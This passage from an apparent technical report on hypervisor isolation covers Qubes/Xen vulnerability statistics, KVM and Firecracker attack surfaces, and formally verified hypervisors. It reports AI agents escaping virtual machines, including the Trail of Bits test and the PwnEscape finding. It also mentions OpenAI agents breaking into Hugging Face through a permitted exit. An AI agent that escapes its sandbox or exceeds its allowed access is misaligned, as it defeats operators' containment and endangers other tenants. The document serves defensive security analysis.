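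Qubes's own code accounts for a small share of the flaws partly because there is far less of it than of Xen, so the small share does not mean that it is better written. The display code, for example, adds only about 2,500 lines of C to dom0. Per line, Qubes's own code may have had more published flaws than Xen's. Cloud companies also have strong reasons to search Xen for bugs, whereas few people outside the project have as much reason to search the Qubes clipboard.

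Some of the 22 were serious. A bulletin from May 2023 described memory corruption in qrexec's handling of service requests, the mechanism that has to withstand a hostile qube. The bug was in the code that checked the length of requests, and it was introduced with a new message type that allowed much longer ones.

### A level rate after 2018

The project published only 12 bulletins from 2011 to 2014 and then 11 in 2015 alone. De Gregorio applied several statistical methods to the quarterly counts, and all of them placed the main change at the start of 2015. Afterwards the rate was 2.8 times as high. To find out whether it went on rising, De Gregorio fitted a model to the yearly counts:

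log λₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂(t − 2018)₊

Here λₜ is the expected number of bulletins in year *t*. The last term is zero until 2018, so the slope is β₁ before that year and β₁ + β₂ after it. De Gregorio chose 2018 because it roughly marks the change to Qubes 4. The later slope was −0.058, a fall of almost 6% a year, which is too small to distinguish from no change (*p* = 0.208).

De Gregorio treated 2025 as incomplete because the data ended in August, and repeated the calculation without it, which gave a slope of almost exactly zero. But Qubes OS's own list has no further bulletins until March 2026, so 2025 had only three, compared with an average of ten a year from 2018 to 2024.

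### Flaws in the processor

All but one of the 24 processor bulletins concerned transient execution or microcode, the updatable instructions inside the processor. A modern processor predicts which instructions a program will need next and runs them early. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its caches and other internal buffers. A program in one qube can measure those traces, usually by timing its own memory accesses, and deduce another qube's data.

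Rutkowska and Wojtczuk had foreseen a simpler form of this in 2010. They worried that a hostile program could monitor the processor's cache to work out an encryption key while another virtual machine was generating it. As one remedy, they considered preventing two virtual machines from running at the same time on different cores of the same processor, which would have made the system much slower.

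The first bulletin on transient execution appeared in January 2018, and 23 of the 73 bulletins from then until August 2025 (31.5%) concern such flaws. Splitting dom0 does not protect against them, because all the qubes run on the same processor. Xen's developers can reduce the damage in software, but many fixes depend on new microcode from Intel or AMD.

In November 2023 the project announced that earlier fixes for two of these flaws were not fully effective. A month later it announced that machines with a certain version of dom0's kernel had not been loading microcode updates.

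### How many Xen flaws reach Qubes

The project also keeps a list of every Xen advisory and whether it affects Qubes. When it introduced the list in 2017, it reported in *Xen Security Advisory (XSA) Tracker* that 17 of the 203 advisories published since March 2011 (8.4%) affected Qubes, and said that Qubes had "typically not been affected". De Gregorio found that the total had reached 113 of 464 (24.4%) by 27 January 2026.

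Subtracting the older figures shows that 96 of 261 advisories since the spring of 2017, or 37%, affected Qubes. If the project judged both periods by the same criteria, an advisory was more than four times as likely to affect Qubes in the later period as in the earlier one. The criteria may have differed, however. Qubes OS's *Xen security advisory (XSA) tracker* documentation states that flaws that only allow denial of service, such as crashing the machine, count as not affecting Qubes, but the 2017 announcement does not mention that rule. The totals seem comparable because both sets of statistics leave out unused advisory numbers.

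Processor flaws explain part of the increase, because they affect almost every system and the Xen Project issues advisories for many of them. But the study includes only 24 processor bulletins, so these flaws can hardly account for most of the 96 advisories.

Qubes OS judged that nine of the 13 advisories of 28 July 2026 did not affect it. It was protected from six of them, nearly half of the batch, because they concerned features that it disables or never uses, such as pygrub and the second version of Xen's grant tables. Of the other three, one applied only to newer versions of Xen, one let a qube learn information only about itself, and one allowed only denial of service. For a user who also needs the machine to stay up, the denial-of-service advisory would count too, making five relevant advisories instead of four.

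*Qubes Security Bulletin 116* (2026) covers the four flaws that did affect Qubes OS. On a machine with default settings, an ordinary qube could have exploited only one of them directly, a grant-copying flaw that let Xen check permissions on one page and copy another. Stub domains gave no protection against that flaw, but they did against two others, which an attacker could exploit only after breaking into a stub domain through a separate bug in QEMU. The fourth applied only if the user had changed certain memory settings.

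### Why a level rate says little about what remains

A bulletin appears when somebody finds a flaw and reports it, so the counts depend on how many people are searching and where. An attacker who keeps a flaw secret adds nothing to the count. De Gregorio makes no claims about undiscovered flaws or actual break-ins. A single bulletin can also cover many flaws; one in October 2017 dealt with eight Xen advisories and a problem in the display.

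A level rate does not show that the stock of flaws is running out. De Gregorio tested several models that make a similar assumption, in which discoveries speed up and then tail off. The best of them estimated the eventual number of bulletins at 241, with a range of 160 to 729. It predicted the next year's count no better than the average of the previous three years, and both were off by about 2.7 bulletins on average.

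Extrapolating that three-year average gives seven bulletins for 2026. At least 16 had appeared by late November, since the year began with QSB-110 and Intruder's *CVE-2026-119783* page mentions QSB-125. No earlier year had more than 13. If the true rate were still ten a year, chance alone would produce 16 or more about one year in twenty, so the bulletin count alone is weak evidence that the rate has changed.

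Xen's advisories show the same trend more strongly. The advisory numbers rose from 479 in January to 535 on 26 November, so there were up to 56 advisories in ten months. The average over the previous fifteen years was about 31 a year. The Xen Project published eight on 13 October alone, according to CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Xen* (2026), a notice from the French government's computer security team.

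### Grant copy and the flaws found with Claude

An AI model found at least one of these flaws. On 3 November 2026 the Xen Project disclosed two more flaws in grant copy, the operation that copies data between guests, and credited Anthropic with finding them using its Claude model. A researcher at the security firm Ada Logics confirmed the finding, and CodeAnt AI later reported the same issue independently. The case shows that AI models can find serious flaws in code that people had examined for years, though a single credit doesn't explain the whole increase in advisories.

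When a guest requests several copies within the same page, Xen reuses permission checks to save time, but it sometimes reused a check when it should have made a new one. According to The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026), a hostile guest could use this to read and change the memory of other guests, including dom0. The flaws affected every supported release and configuration of Qubes, and the only remedy was a patch.

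Every version of Xen since 4.6, released in 2015, contained these flaws. They were therefore present through most of the years in which De Gregorio found a steady rate, but they could not appear in any bulletin. In July, the Xen Project had even fixed a different flaw in the same operation.

On 26 November the Xen Project disclosed three more memory flaws. Processors cache recent address translations, and Xen has to clear the old entries when it takes a memory page away from a guest. Intruder's *CVE-2026-119782* page explains that Xen sometimes released the memory before clearing those entries. Xen could then give the memory to another guest while the previous owner could still access it.

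### A shell command in dom0

The flaws had much the same origins in 2026 as in earlier years. Of the year's first nine bulletins, three concerned Xen, four concerned the processor, one concerned a screensaver that could be bypassed at login, and one concerned Qubes's own code. One of the processor bulletins, Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 117* (2026), covers Intel firmware.

Qubes OS's *QSB-118* (2026) describes a flaw in Qubes's own code that gave an attacker full control of the machine. The flaw involves `qvm-copy-to-vm`, a tool that copies files from dom0 to a qube. When the copy ends, the qube sends back an error code and the name of the last file it received. If there was an error, dom0 displays a message that includes this name.

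The tool built a shell command to show the error message and placed the file name between single quotation marks. It first replaced double quotation marks and unusual characters in the name, but not single quotation marks. A hostile qube could therefore report an error and return a file name with a single quotation mark that ended the quoted text, followed by a command that dom0's shell would run. The attacker had to wait until the user copied a file from dom0 to the compromised qube.

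The OpenClaw script for Qubes made a similar mistake by placing an agent's text inside a shell command, but here the command ran in dom0. The version of the copying tool that runs inside qubes did not have the flaw, because it passes the message to the dialog program as a separate argument and uses no shell. Qubes's list of security-critical code includes the program that receives copied files in a qube but not the dom0 tool that sends them, so an audit of only the listed components would have missed the flaw.

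### Patches in testing and code outside the record

Most users have to wait for the patch after a flaw is made public. De Gregorio examined five bulletins from 2019 to 2025. In each case, Qubes put the fixed packages in a testing repository on the day of publication and planned to release them to ordinary users about two weeks later. It followed the same schedule for the November grant-copy flaws. The delay lets volunteers catch faulty updates, but it gives attackers about two weeks to use the published description of the flaw. Users can get the fixes sooner by installing from the testing repository.

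The bulletins also leave out flaws in software that other people build on Qubes. SecureDrop Workstation, which journalists use to open documents from anonymous sources, runs on Qubes and keeps USB devices in a separate qube. In November 2026, SecureDrop's *Advisory* disclosed that a flaw in its code for attaching USB devices automatically could have let a compromised qube attach any device. SecureDrop knew of no attacks that used the flaw. The bulletins likewise don't cover flaws in the scripts that people write to let AI agents manage qubes.

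## Linux KVM: AI agents and researchers against the virtual machine boundary

Few people run AI agents on Xen or Qubes OS. According to *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), the largest providers usually isolate code in very small virtual machines (microVMs), such as those run by Amazon's Firecracker, or under gVisor, a program that stands in for most of the Linux kernel. Much open-source agent software relies on Docker containers, which share the host's kernel. Firecracker uses KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, and so does QEMU on most Linux machines, so KVM probably confines most agents that have their own virtual machine. In 2026, researchers used AI models to attack KVM.

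A virtual machine protects much better than a container. In the spring of 2026, a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail let a program in one container tamper with data that other containers on the host were using. E2B, which rents out sandboxes for agents, gives each sandbox its own Firecracker microVM and its own kernel. E2B says the flaw could not be used to attack one sandbox from another.

### The trusted code on a KVM host

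A KVM host has no dom0 to split up, because Linux does dom0's work itself. An operator relies on several layers of software, as well as the processor and its firmware, to keep an agent inside its guest.

| Layer | What it does for the guest | What an attacker gains by breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| KVM | Runs the guest's code and manages its memory | The whole host |
| The rest of the host kernel | Drives the hardware and confines ordinary programs | The whole host |
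| The host's network path | Carries and filters the guest's traffic | The whole host if the flaw is in the kernel, otherwise a way past the filter |
| QEMU or Firecracker | Presents a disk, a network card and other devices | One process on the host |
| Helper libraries, such as libslirp | Do part of QEMU's work, such as connecting the guest to the network | The same QEMU process |

A flaw in the host kernel endangers every guest, as a flaw in an undivided dom0 does on Xen. By contrast, an attacker who takes over a QEMU or Firecracker process on a well-run server gains very few privileges. But developers often start QEMU from their own accounts, and an attacker inside that process can then read their files without exploiting another flaw.

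Attackers have another reason to prefer KVM. Wilhelm (2021), writing for Google's Project Zero, which looks for unknown flaws, assumed that the big cloud providers do not use unmodified QEMU but thought they had probably not changed KVM much. A flaw in KVM may therefore work against many providers, whatever program each runs on top of it.

### What Firecracker removes and what it leaves

Amazon built Firecracker for cloud services that run many small jobs for different customers. Its design paper, *Firecracker*, explains that developing for clear goals was much easier than writing a program for all uses, because the developers could make assumptions about what guests would need. A server job needs no screen, sound card or USB port, so a Firecracker guest gets little more than a disk, a network card, a serial console and a keyboard whose only button stops the guest.

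According to the paper, QEMU has more than 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker has about 50,000, which is 96% fewer. Amazon's developers also wrote Firecracker in Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C.

A companion program called the jailer starts Firecracker and limits the files it can see, the resources it can use and the system calls it can make, according to iximiuz Labs, a training site for system administrators. An attacker who takes over Firecracker from inside a guest must then also find a flaw in the host kernel, and the system call filter keeps much of the kernel out of reach.

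Replacing QEMU with Firecracker removes about 1.35 million lines from the trusted computing base, but the host kernel remains, including KVM, which Firecracker's design paper counts at 120,000 lines. The host kernel is larger than the code removed. Even the kernel that Murray and colleagues measured in 2008 was larger, and Linux as a whole has grown several-fold since.

Firecracker also changes which code handles the guest's network traffic. On a desktop, QEMU often passes this traffic to libslirp, a library that runs inside the QEMU process. Firecracker passes it to the host kernel's network code, which all the guests share. The operator no longer has to trust libslirp, but a hostile guest can now send traffic directly to the most privileged software on the machine.

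Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5747* describes a flaw in Firecracker itself, in its support for PCI, the standard way of connecting devices inside a PC. An attacker with root in a guest could crash the Firecracker process and, in certain set-ups, might have been able to run code on the host. Firecracker's original design had no PCI support, so a later feature introduced the flaw. According to Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough*, Anthropic reported the flaw in April 2026, and Amazon patched it quickly and said it had not affected any of its cloud services.

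### The Trail of Bits test

In August 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a direct test of the virtual machine boundary, *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026). Dinaburg gave an agent full control of a guest and told it to break out and read a file on the host. The agent ran on GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. The guest ran under QEMU and KVM on Dinaburg's development machine, which used Debian 12, an older Linux distribution that changes slowly.

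The agent worked for about 12 hours at a stretch with very little guidance. It downloaded source code and research papers, wrote its own test programs and gave up on approaches that failed. Dinaburg's main job was to restart the machine whenever the agent froze it.

The first attack used Januscape, a KVM flaw that a researcher had disclosed a few weeks earlier and that was still present in Dinaburg's kernel. Nobody had published a working attack, so the agent wrote one. The host froze about an hour after the start. Dinaburg counts this as the first of three escapes because he has no doubt that the agent would have succeeded after more revision, but the test actually produced one crash and two escapes.

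Dinaburg then installed the latest kernel that Debian 12 offered, and the agent turned to libslirp, which Debian 12 still shipped with a publicly known flaw. The agent also noticed that libslirp's developers had since fixed another bug without labelling it a security problem, and it combined the two to escape. Dinaburg had not known what libslirp was, although it was part of his TCB.

For the last round, he built libslirp and QEMU from their latest source code and left out the QEMU features he didn't need. The agent studied the source of the host kernel, QEMU and their libraries until it could escape reliably by chaining four flaws. CyberInsider lists one flaw in QEMU, two in KVM and one in libslirp. Three were new. Linux's developers had already fixed the other, a KVM flaw, without recognising it as a security problem, and the fix had not reached Debian's kernel.

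Dinaburg also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the host again, through other Linux kernel flaws that developers had already fixed, but it did not escape. Firecracker was the only environment it failed to escape, according to the security newsletter tl;dr sec's issue *VMs won't contain Cyber-capable Agents, AWS AI Security Analyst, Decompilers vs LLMs*.

### How far the result carries

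The set-up favoured the agent in some ways. Dinaburg started it on the host, with a connection into the guest, so that the crashes he expected wouldn't interrupt its work. This made cheating possible, but he accepted the risk because he could check the finished attack afterwards. An agent that started inside the guest would probably find it harder to learn which kernel and libraries the host used, and it would lose track of its work each time the machine froze.

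Dinaburg had also switched off the host's protections against transient-execution flaws in the processor, which some people do for speed. The agent noticed this and tried to use those flaws to read the host's memory, but the method was too unreliable. The four flaws in its final chain were all in software, so leaving the protections on would probably not have stopped the attack.

The test involved one model and one person's computer, so it shows that such escapes are possible but not how often they would succeed. It also doesn't show whether an agent would try to escape without being told to, or how often a prompt injection could make it try. But models have improved since. tl;dr sec considers OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra more than an incremental advance on GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier generation's general model.

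Januscape threatened systems well beyond Dinaburg's own. Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* reports that the flaw was 16 years old. Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, warned that it threatened public clouds in particular, because they run untrusted guests and some offer nested virtualisation, which lets a guest run its own virtual machines. According to Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026), it affected KVM on both Intel and AMD processors.

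Operators who could not update at once could turn off nested virtualisation. iximiuz Labs did so after a series of serious flaws in KVM and the kernel, and had to suspend its course on Firecracker, which needs the feature. Some operators may have wrongly believed that they had turned it off. Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) warns that machines with a certain kind of boot loader ignored the commonly suggested setting and gave no error message.

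### PwnEscape and the Vercel challenge

Dinaburg's agent attacked a machine that one developer had set up for himself. In August 2026 Vercel, a cloud company whose customers run code written by AI agents, invited researchers to break out of its commercial sandbox. It set aside $1 million to pay those who succeeded, up to $50,000 per report.

*Vercel launches public bounty to test sandbox escape* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes how Vercel runs each sandbox as a Firecracker microVM with its own kernel, on a physical server rented from Amazon. Vercel treats the microVM as the security boundary and assumes that the code inside is hostile and controls the guest's kernel. A firewall on the host, where the guest cannot change it, checks outgoing connections. It can also add passwords and keys to outgoing requests, so those secrets never have to enter the guest. For its bounty, Vercel refused to pay for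 flaws found only by analysing code and required researchers to demonstrate a break in the boundary.

The challenge produced one finding that Vercel rated critical. Paulos Yibelo and his colleagues at the security firm pwn.ai wanted to know how much a guest could influence the host's kernel without attacking KVM. Yibelo recounts in *PwnEscape* that they found a flaw in Linux's network code within three days. They saw no misconfiguration at Vercel and considered its sandbox better protected than the industry norm. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reasoning, while the researchers directed the work and checked its results on their own machines.

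Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported on 5 October that Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, had initially announced the discovery as a new flaw in KVM. The flaw turned out to be in the kernel's network code, which is trusted as much as KVM and Firecracker but is part of neither. A line-by-line audit of both programs would therefore have missed it.

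The researchers demonstrated only part of the attack on the live service. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that a guest in Vercel's production sandboxes could repeatedly read small pieces of the host's memory, and that Vercel confirmed this. Vercel said none of the reports it received demonstrated access to customers' data. Yibelo crashed and took control of hosts only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. In his November follow-up, *Firecracker VM Escape*, he reported using the same flaw to gain root on a Firecracker host.

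| Attack | Layer that failed | Result on a live service | Result in a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinaburg's agent, old kernel | KVM | Not tried | Host crash |
| Dinaburg's agent, updated kernel | libslirp | Not tried | Escape |
| Dinaburg's agent, rebuilt QEMU and libslirp | QEMU, KVM and libslirp | Not tried | Escape |
| Dinaburg's agent, Firecracker | Host kernel | Not tried | Host crash, no escape |
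| PwnEscape | Host kernel's network code | Guest read host memory | Host crash and root on the host |

All but one of these attacks used a flaw in the host's Linux kernel, which includes KVM. Firecracker does not replace that code, and its jailer protects the kernel mainly from a Firecracker process that an attacker has already taken over. The guest can still reach KVM and the network code directly, because it needs both to do its work.

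The kernel's maintainers rated PwnEscape 9.3 out of 10 for severity, but nobody has reported a real attack that used it. To exploit it, an attacker must already be running code in a guest. This requirement protects a company whose guests run only its own software, but anyone with an account can meet it on a service that runs agents for the public. The first fix is a single kernel change, which its author describes as only a partial measure.

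### The exits an operator allows

Other incidents in 2026 did not depend on a flaw in the virtual machine. *Die VM hält den Agenten nicht auf* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July after leaving their test environment through its one permitted exit, an internal server for fetching software packages. In October, *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reported that researchers at the security firm AIR could get data out of Vercel's sandbox through a server on its approved list. The TCB therefore includes every service an agent may contact and the settings that permit that contact, since one wrong setting can open an exit that no hypervisor will block.

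### What smaller code and faster patches achieve

Dinaburg concludes that people can no longer assume that "a mere VM" will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, the security writer Schneier (2026) says of this approach, "It won't work", and quotes Dinaburg's explanation that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much attack surface, and that even a display adds to it.

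That is stronger than what Dinaburg found. He recommends Firecracker, which also runs virtual machines, and his agent could not escape from it. His test suggests that a general-purpose virtual machine on a slowly updated host does not contain an agent of this ability. One failed attempt is weak evidence that Firecracker can contain such an agent, particularly since PwnEscape later gave Yibelo root on a Firecracker host. But the agent had escaped from QEMU even after Dinaburg cut it down and updated it, so the smaller program did make the task harder.

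The case for fast patching is stronger than the title of Dinaburg's article suggests. Each of his agent's attacks, including the crash under Firecracker, used at least one flaw that developers had already fixed. None of the attacks would have worked as performed on a host with the newest kernel and libraries. The agent might well have found a substitute, since it had discovered other flaws in QEMU and libslirp that its final chain didn't need, but this would have taken more work.

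Distributions such as Debian 12 keep old versions of programs and copy security fixes into them. This spares users disruptive changes, but someone must recognise which fixes matter for security. An agent can read every change that developers publish, including those without a security label, and work out what each one fixed. Dinaburg therefore now considers a fast-updating distribution a requirement.

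A simple model shows how much the delay matters. Suppose that developers publish *r* fixes a year for flaws that a guest could use against its host, that these arrive at random times, and that an operator installs each one *d* days later. The chance that at least one published flaw is open on a given day is

1 − e^(−*rd*/365)

If *r* is 12, a host whose operator takes 60 days to install each fix is exposed 86% of the time. Cutting the delay to 14 days lowers this to 37%, and cutting it to 3 days lowers it to 9%. The value of 12 is only an illustration, and faster patching helps less if *r* is very high. With 200 such fixes a year, a 3-day delay would still leave the host exposed 81% of the time.

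Operators can't always move that fast. A new kernel usually requires a restart, so the operator has to stop the guests or move them to another machine first. Qubes OS holds most updates back for about two weeks so volunteers can catch faulty ones. Distributions also release patches at different speeds. In May 2026, The Record reported that AlmaLinux and Ubuntu had published patches for Dirty Frag, a pair of kernel flaws related to Copy Fail, while Debian, SUSE, Fedora and Amazon Linux were still working on theirs.

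Fast patching also doesn't protect against a flaw that nobody has reported, such as PwnEscape before Yibelo's team found it. The operator depends on such flaws being expensive to find, and AI is lowering that cost. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, describes an automated search of the Linux kernel that found 948 flaws through which an ordinary program could gain root. The search cost $1.2 million in model usage, or about $1,270 per flaw, whereas Google had paid $250,000 for Januscape.

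The two prices measure different things. Google's payment was a reward and includes no estimate of the finder's costs, and a flaw that lets a guest attack its host is rarer than one usable by a program already on the host. A guest could not use most of OpenAI's 948 flaws directly, because the guest's programs run on its own kernel. But an attacker who has taken over a QEMU or Firecracker process needs this kind of flaw to reach the rest of the machine. The jailer's system call filter probably blocks many of them, which is a good reason to use it.

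OpenAI's system also wrote a patch for each flaw it found, so the same search can help defenders. A fix in Linux eventually protects everyone who installs it, whereas an attacker has to keep finding new flaws. Edera, which sells a competing way of isolating workloads, argues from the Firecracker flaw that AI will explore even the smallest and best-written code faster than people can audit and patch it. But if code is small enough for an attacker to explore completely, its developers can do the same before they release it. Edera's argument is stronger for the Linux kernel, which is far larger and gains new code in every release.

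An operator can also make an attack harder to carry out. Dinaburg's agent froze the host several times while developing its attacks, and on a commercial service somebody would notice such crashes. CyberInsider's recommended precautions include detailed logs, active monitoring, and fresh guests that run only briefly. A 12-hour search cannot finish in a guest that lasts an hour. These measures work best against an agent that has to develop its attack on the service itself. Yibelo's team practised on copies of Vercel's set-up, and someone who arrives with a finished attack needs little time and may cause no crashes.

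The harm an escape does to the operator depends on what else is on the machine. If an agent has a computer to itself, with no private files or passwords on it, the agent gains little by escaping beyond a better position on the network. Most cloud services can't afford a separate computer for each agent and put many customers' guests on one host, where a single kernel flaw can expose them all. Firecracker has already removed most of the code above the kernel, so reducing the risk much further means changing the kernel or the hardware, for example with a formally verified replacement for KVM's core or with processors that keep guests' memory secret even from a compromised host.

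## Formally verified hypervisors: seL4, SeKVM and their successors

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, with a computer checking every step. Unlike testing, which covers only the inputs tried, a proof covers every possible input, and it comes closer than any audit to Anderson's demand for a reference monitor that can be analysed completely. In 2009, seL4 became the first whole operating system kernel to be proved correct. Verifying even a few thousand lines of code can take years of work, so work on both SeKVM and Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine began by separating a small core from a much larger hypervisor.

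### What a proof establishes

A specification describes what each operation should do, but not how. For an operation that gives a guest a page of memory, the specification might be that the guest's page *g* now refers to physical page *p* and nothing else has changed. The implementation is the real code, with its locks, pointers and multi-level page tables. The proof shows that the code can never do anything the specification rules out, a property called functional correctness.

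The seL4 and Amazon teams developed their proofs with Isabelle/HOL, and the SeKVM team used a similar program called Coq. Both are proof assistants, which Amazon's *Isabelle/HOL* describes as automated tools for proofs about mathematics, hardware or software.

Functional correctness does not prevent a leak that the specification permits. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney research group that created seL4, warns that proofs establish what someone stated, "not necessarily what you mean or what you want". Verifiers therefore also prove security properties of the specification, and these then hold for the code.

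The usual way to state confidentiality is noninterference. Amazon Science's *EC2's formally verified "isolation engine" provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains it with two small machines, each with a public and a private register. An observer sees only the public registers, which start with the same value, so the machines look identical. Both then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register holds a certain value. If only one machine's private register holds it, the public registers will differ, and the observer will have learned something about the private ones.

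Write *s* ≈ *t* if an observer cannot tell state *s* from state *t*. Noninterference requires that, for every such pair and every step the system can take,

if *s* ≈ *t*, then step(*s*) ≈ step(*t*)

If no single step reveals private data to the observer, no sequence of steps does either. For an AI agent, the observer is the agent's guest and the private data is the other guests' memory. The theorem then covers anything the agent tries, including attacks nobody has thought of, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

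### seL4: 8,500 lines and 11 person-years

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that only a few basic mechanisms run with full privilege. Drivers, file systems and everything else run as ordinary processes. According to Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, the kernel has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions in mainstream operating systems.

The first seL4 proof covered 8,500 lines of C. It took 11 person-years, not counting work on reusable tools, and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 24 lines of proof for each line of code. The proofs have since grown to more than a million lines. Heiser says the effort was no greater than for other code written to very high standards, but that only a widely reused program could justify it.

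Size matters even more for proofs than for audits, because proof effort grows with the square of the specification's length. Dividing a specification into *k* equal and independent modules would reduce the effort by a factor of *k*. But the parts of a good microkernel depend heavily on one another, so seL4's developers could gain little this way and had to keep the whole kernel small.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In that time, developers found small defects in every kind of unverified code, including the boot code and the assumptions about hardware and compilers. They also found defects in the unverified support for multiple cores and for virtualisation on Intel chips. The foundation promotes seL4, so it has an interest in this record, but where the defects occurred is good evidence that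 the proofs made a difference.

Heiser argues that verification takes the kernel out of the TCB, because nobody has to trust what has been proved. The kernel remains in the TCB by Murray and colleagues' definition, since a fault in it would still expose every guest. The proof is a strong reason to think the kernel deserves to be trusted.

How much of this verification a user gets depends on the processor. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with two later updates: the Foundation's 2026 announcement of a confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm, and Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, which lists the processors for which a further proof shows that the compiled program matches the C code.

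| Processor | Verified with hardware virtualisation | Functional correctness | Integrity and confidentiality | Compiled code proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, without virtualisation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, with virtualisation | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | No | Yes | No | No |

An AI agent normally needs a Linux guest, and only the 64-bit Arm version of seL4 combines virtualisation with the security proofs. Users of that version still have to trust the compiler. On an Intel or AMD server, the agent's guest would run on unverified virtualisation code. All of seL4's proofs also assume a single processor core, while Amazon's newest Arm server chip has 192.

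### Why drivers and device emulation can stay unverified

seL4 cannot run a Linux guest by itself. The guest needs a virtual machine monitor, a program that emulates its devices and handles the events that interrupt it, as QEMU does on KVM. On seL4, each guest has its own monitor, which runs as an unprivileged process. An agent that breaks into its monitor gains control only of its own guest, so the monitor belongs to that guest's TCB and to no other's.

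seL4 enforces this separation with capabilities. A capability is a token, kept by the kernel, that names one object, such as a page of memory, and lists what its holder may do with it. A monitor without a capability for another guest's memory has no way to map it. In standard Xen, by contrast, any program with root in dom0 could ask to map any page.

Capabilities also govern the memory that the kernel needs. After startup, seL4 hands all free memory to the first user process, which divides it among the others. A process that needs a new page table has to supply the memory for it. A hostile guest therefore cannot exhaust the kernel's memory the way a Xen guest could exhaust the XenStore service's memory.

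Device drivers run outside the kernel too. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, has its own Ethernet driver of 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same chip has 4,775. Developers can also run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine, much like a driver domain on Xen. Heiser says that the kernel's isolation, including its use of an IOMMU, keeps such a virtual machine from compromising the rest of the system.

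But none of seL4's verified configurations covers the IOMMU. The driver's virtual machine contains a whole Linux kernel, and a mistake in the IOMMU code could let that kernel use a device to access other guests' memory. Keeping the driver outside the other guests' TCB therefore depends on unverified code, in the area Murray and colleagues considered most dangerous.

The security proofs also depend on how the system is configured. Integrity holds only if isolated components have no write access to one another. Confidentiality holds between security domains, which the kernel runs on a special schedule, but not necessarily between individual programs. A verified start-up program can build the system from a written description, but only in some configurations.

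Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it provides so little, and says that most successful projects needed help from its creators or hired several of their graduates. The Chinese carmaker NIO has used seL4 in electric cars since 2024. In 2021 the US defence research agency DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. Cars and drones run a fixed set of programs, but a service that starts a new Linux guest for every agent needs far more from its hypervisor.

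### SeKVM: a small core beneath Linux

In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, Li, Li and colleagues at Columbia University (2021) set out to verify a hypervisor that people already used. KVM and the Linux kernel around it contain more than two million lines of code, far too many to verify, so the researchers split KVM into two parts. KCore contains 3,800 lines of their own code and a cryptographic library that others had verified. KServ contains everything else, including the Linux host kernel. The proof assumes that an attacker controls KServ.

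The design relies on a feature of Arm processors, which have a privilege level for hypervisors above the one for ordinary kernels. KCore runs at the higher level and Linux at the lower one. Linux's memory accesses then go through a second stage of address translation, just like a guest's, and only KCore can change the tables. Li, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor*, describe how a page of memory changes hands:

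1. KCore maps free memory into Linux's table, so that Linux can decide which pages to give to which guest.
2. When Linux assigns a page to a guest, KCore checks that no device belonging to Linux or another guest can reach it. It then removes the page from Linux's table and adds it to the guest's.
3. If Linux later tries to read the page, the processor stops the access and hands control to KCore, which refuses it.
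4. When the guest shuts down, KCore erases the page before returning it to Linux.

KCore also saves a guest's registers in its own memory before Linux runs, and it checks every IOMMU change that Linux's driver requests. Linux therefore cannot map guests' memory or rewrite their registers, the powers that made dom0 so dangerous on standard Xen.

Linux still handles disks and networks. A guest can share selected pages with Linux for this purpose, but has to encrypt whatever it sends. Strict noninterference would forbid this, because encrypted data still depends on the guest's secrets. Li and colleagues therefore replaced such data in the proof with arbitrary numbers that reveal nothing about the guest, and proved that no other information leaks. The proof assumes that the encryption works and that the guest doesn't disclose its own secrets.

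The verification took two person-years. The researchers wrote about 33,000 lines of Coq by hand, including a model of multicore hardware with shared page tables and caches.

### A leak that a correctness proof can miss

Li and colleagues use a deliberately faulty function to show why multiple cores make proofs harder. The function takes a lock, points a guest's page table entry at the wrong physical page, corrects the entry and releases the lock. The final table is right, so earlier proof methods would have treated this function as equivalent to a correct one. But the processor reads page tables without waiting for software locks. If the guest is running on another core, it can use the wrong entry before the correction and read another guest's page. SeKVM's proof therefore has to account for every intermediate value that another core might read.

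The work also exposed bugs in HypSec, the unverified system on which the researchers based KCore. HypSec removed pages from the IOMMU's tables without clearing the IOMMU's cached copies of the old entries, so a device might have kept its access to those pages. Xen's developers disclosed a similar mistake in 2026. The researchers found most of the bugs in KCore during the noninterference proofs, which showed that the code matched its specification but the specification was insecure.

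### What SeKVM costs and whom it protects

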